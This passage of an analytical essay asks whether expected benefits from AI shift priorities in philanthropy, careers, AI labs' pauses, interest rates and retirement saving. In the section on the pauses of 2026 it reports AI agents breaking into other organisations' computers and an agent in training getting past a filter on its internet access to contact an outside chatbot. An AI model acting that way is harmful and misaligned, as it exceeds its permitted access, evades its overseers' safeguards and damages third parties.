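The good news improved people's view of AI's effect on the environment by about 21 points. It also increased interest in buying AI-controlled thermostats and raised support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. But support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies fell by only 4 points, which was not significant at the 5% level. The bad news raised support for stricter rules by about 5 points, which was significant.

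Hearing about the benefits made people want more of the technology, but it didn't clearly make them want fewer safeguards. It also had no significant effect on what they expected AI to do for humanity in general. However, a message about thermostats describes a much smaller benefit than a cure for aging, and people who read for a few minutes in a survey may react differently from a foundation director who has thought about AI for years.

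The director can also check whether a reaction makes sense, for example by calculating how much value a project keeps. The psychological effect in Meijers and Rutjens's theory would be more worrying, because it doesn't depend on such a calculation. A person could feel less urgency about pandemics after reading that AI will cure cancer, even though a cancer cure has little to do with pandemics.

### Money and careers moving toward AI

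Spending on AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave the field about $400 million in 2025 and was expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation gave the field nothing in 2025 but was expected to give $250 million in 2026.

Career advice has shifted too. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put most of its new effort into helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence go well, though it left its older material on other problems online. Its main reasons were that such AI might arrive by about 2030 and could be extremely dangerous. Fear of powerful AI explains this change in priorities much better than hope for a cure or an end to war.

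The same is true of changes among longtermists. Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026) describes a move away from extinction and toward other dangers, above all a few people using AI to seize power. In the discussion, MacAskill reported a survey he had run at a February meeting on existential security. Respondents ranked biological risk fifth of nine priorities, behind concentration of power, misaligned AI, AI's effect on how people reason and coordinate, and government after advanced AI. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they might not be typical.

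Hutchinson's explanations include more promising alignment research, the pace of AI progress and worse government in the United States. She also suspects that some people, perhaps including herself, are following the general mood. She does not list an expectation that AI will soon end pandemics among her explanations. MacAskill gave a different reason to worry less about extinction from a pandemic, which is that another species capable of technology would probably evolve while Earth remained habitable. A director who moved money out of biosecurity for that reason would have to accept a very impersonal view of what matters.

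Two large philanthropies seem to act on the hope of medical benefits from AI. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The next month, Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg said the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative would focus its giving mainly on Biohub, their network of biology institutes, which would put AI at the center of its research.

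The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the OpenAI Foundation are spending more on biology now because they expect present AI to make biological research more productive, rather than waiting for superintelligence to do the work. But this expectation doesn't fully explain their spending. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative adopted the goal of helping to cure, prevent or manage all diseases in 2016, long before the current AI boom, and by 2025 it was also withdrawing from some social causes for other reasons. The OpenAI Foundation had far more money to give away because its stake in OpenAI had soared in value, so its $25 billion commitment doesn't show that it took anything from other work.

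### Whether other existential risks lost their funding

One commenter on Rethink Priorities' work on the subject claimed that funding for existential risks other than AI had "fallen dramatically". This is largely right for nuclear risk. To make up for the loss of the MacArthur Foundation's 45% share, the other funders would have had to give 82% more.

MacArthur announced its departure from nuclear funding in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, after a review of whether its nuclear program was achieving its aims. Expectations about AI are therefore a poor explanation for the field's largest loss of funding. They might help explain why so few funders took MacArthur's place, though it is hard to know what other funders would have done without those expectations. Longview Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety, helped start a $10 million consortium in 2025 to revive nuclear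 philanthropy.

The claim is much less certain for pandemics. One source of money disappeared abruptly in November 2022 for a reason other than AI. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which ended its charitable Future Fund, and biological risk had been one of the fund's main areas.

Since then, some funders have treated AI as a reason to do more. Coefficient Giving opened a call for biosecurity proposals in 2026, explaining that AI could transform human health but also make biological weapons easier to develop. The research organization Pivotal announced a new biodefense fellowship in the discussion of Hutchinson's post. These examples fit the case for reshaping other work, since both organizations treat the years before AI can protect people as especially dangerous.

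Funding for AI can also grow without anyone cutting anything else. Suppose a funder gives $400 million to AI safety and $100 million to biosecurity. If it raises AI safety funding to $1 billion and leaves biosecurity funding alone, biosecurity's share of the total falls from 20% to 9%, though the field has as much money as before. Biosecurity may still lose good people to better-funded AI work, which a table of grants would not show.

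At least one funder, Coefficient Giving, has had enough money to expand several programs at once. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. GiveWell, which recommends programs in global health, announced that Coefficient Giving had increased its support to $175 million for 2026. So AI has not simply replaced its giving to people alive today. This fits Conrad's view that grantmakers outside AI have mostly not adjusted to it.

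We can't tell from these figures whether biosecurity spending as a whole rose or fell after 2020. To check, we would have to follow the same funders over the whole period, adjust for inflation and remove the temporary spending on COVID. We would also have to include governments, which can add or cut more in a year than private donors give in a decade. On the evidence here, the commenter is right about nuclear risk and may be wrong about pandemics, and expected benefits from AI explain little of the decline in either field.

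### Schmidt's bet

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave one of the clearest public examples of letting expected benefits from AI set priorities. At a conference in Washington in October 2024, he discussed the energy AI's data centers would need. He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway, because people weren't organized to meet them, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI and still have the problem.

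His argument has some merit. Suppose unrestricted AI adds 1% to the world's emissions but has some chance of later cutting them by 20% for an equally long period. If that chance is above 5%, unrestricted AI reduces total emissions on average, which makes it worthwhile if we ignore the harm done in the meantime. This holds even if the world is certain to miss its targets, since less warming is better than more.

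But the calculation assumes that constraining AI would remove the whole chance of success. A rule that data centers must pay for new clean electricity might slow AI a little and preserve nearly all of that chance. Schmidt's choice between betting on AI and constraining it leaves out this option. If such a rule prevented the extra emissions and reduced the chance of a solution from 10% to 9.5%, it would avoid 1% of emissions and give up an expected reduction of only 0.1%.

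The remark also doesn't clearly show that Schmidt's hopes for AI caused his view. He has invested in AI companies, and his pessimism about governments would make any climate restriction look less useful to him. Someone who shared his hopes for AI but expected the world to meet its climate goals might well have preferred to protect those goals.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic promise at least as much as Schmidt does, yet both accepted delays in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Axios reported in August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold until August 28. Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and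 security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-use training of its most capable models, along with testing and use of those models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably keep to what it was allowed to do.

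These decisions are better evidence of priorities than a statement in favor of caution, because they slowed the companies down in a close race. They also show that people can expect enormous benefits without treating every delay as unacceptable. By the rough calculation used earlier for Amodei's extra year or two, a two-week delay in ending nearly all deaths would mean about 2.4 million more deaths. That is about 0.03% of humanity, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.03 percentage points.

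A two-week pause in training may delay a cure by much less than two weeks, though, and the companies had more ordinary reasons to stop. Their systems had broken into other organizations' computers, which could lead to lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. A company that expected only modest benefits from AI would also withdraw a product that did this. Because the pauses followed particular failures, they are weak evidence of whether either company would slow down for a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

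Other evidence points to the opposite priority. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, only six days after restarting its largest training run. Both companies seem willing to accept short delays after something goes wrong, but neither has shown that it would accept a delay of years.

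### What interest rates should show

Investors have a financial reason to act on their beliefs. In a 2023 post on the EA Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be either much richer or dead later, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

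A standard approximation for the real interest rate is

r = ρ + p + γ × g.

Here ρ (rho) is how much people prefer the present to the future, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, γ is again how quickly extra consumption loses value, and p is the yearly chance of an event after which money no longer matters. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the rate is 3% when p is zero. Expected growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. A 5% yearly chance that AI makes money irrelevant would raise it from 3% to 8%.

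Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating it. In a later paper, they compared countries and found that real rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth, which supports their premise that such expectations raise rates.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". This matters if AI brings extreme benefits, because cheaper versions of today's goods give people less reason to save, while a therapy they can't buy yet gives them more. People who expect to live for 1,400 years would also need their savings to last much longer than people who expect to die at 80. Expecting a cure for aging could therefore push interest rates down even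 as expecting faster growth pushed them up.

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured how yields on US government bonds changed around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading companies released major AI models. Yields should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a greater chance of extinction. Instead, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and the fall persisted for at least 15 trading days.

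In Andrews and Farboodi's model, "doom" is extinction and "bliss" is growth so fast that scarcity ends. Bond prices can't show which one investors expect, because an extra dollar is worthless in either case. The model implies that an average AI release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.13 percentage points, lowered the growth they expected, or did some of both. Investors may have expected even better AI models and been disappointed.

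The size of the effect is a little suspicious. If it came entirely from changed expectations of doom or bliss, the fifteen releases would have lowered the yearly chance investors assigned to these outcomes by about two percentage points in total. They would have had to start at 2% a year or more, unless other news kept raising their estimate. Three of the release dates fell between November 3 and December 6, 2023, when bond yields were dropping sharply because investors expected the Federal Reserve to cut rates. Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with other dates to allow for such news, but their claim of statistical significance assumes that the release dates were effectively random. With so few releases, the result could still be a coincidence.

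High share prices for AI companies don't settle the question either. Andrews and Farboodi note that a company can make large profits by replacing workers with slightly cheaper AI, without speeding up growth much. Investors may be paying for those profits without expecting either catastrophe or extreme benefits.

### Saving for retirement

Some people say they have changed their own plans, or that others should. Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he didn't save for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. Elon Musk reached the same conclusion from the opposite expectation. On a podcast in January 2026, he advised people not to worry about saving for retirement, because abundance would make it irrelevant in 10 or 20 years.

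These are anecdotes about two unusual people, and one is so rich that we can learn nothing from how much he saves. Researchers could get useful data by asking people when they expect advanced AI and what they think it will do, then tracking how much they save. They would have to compare people of similar age and income, since AI workers are often young and well paid. They would also need to separate people who save less because they expect bliss from people who save less because they expect doom, and to count those who save more because they fear losing their jobs.

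Even a strong belief in transformative AI doesn't justify saving nothing. Suppose someone would normally divide their money equally between working life and retirement, savings earn no interest, and each doubling of spending adds the same amount of well-being. If they believe there is a 30% chance that their savings won't matter, they should save 41% of the money instead of 50%. At an 80% chance they should still save 17%, because there is a 20% chance that they will have nothing else to live on in retirement.
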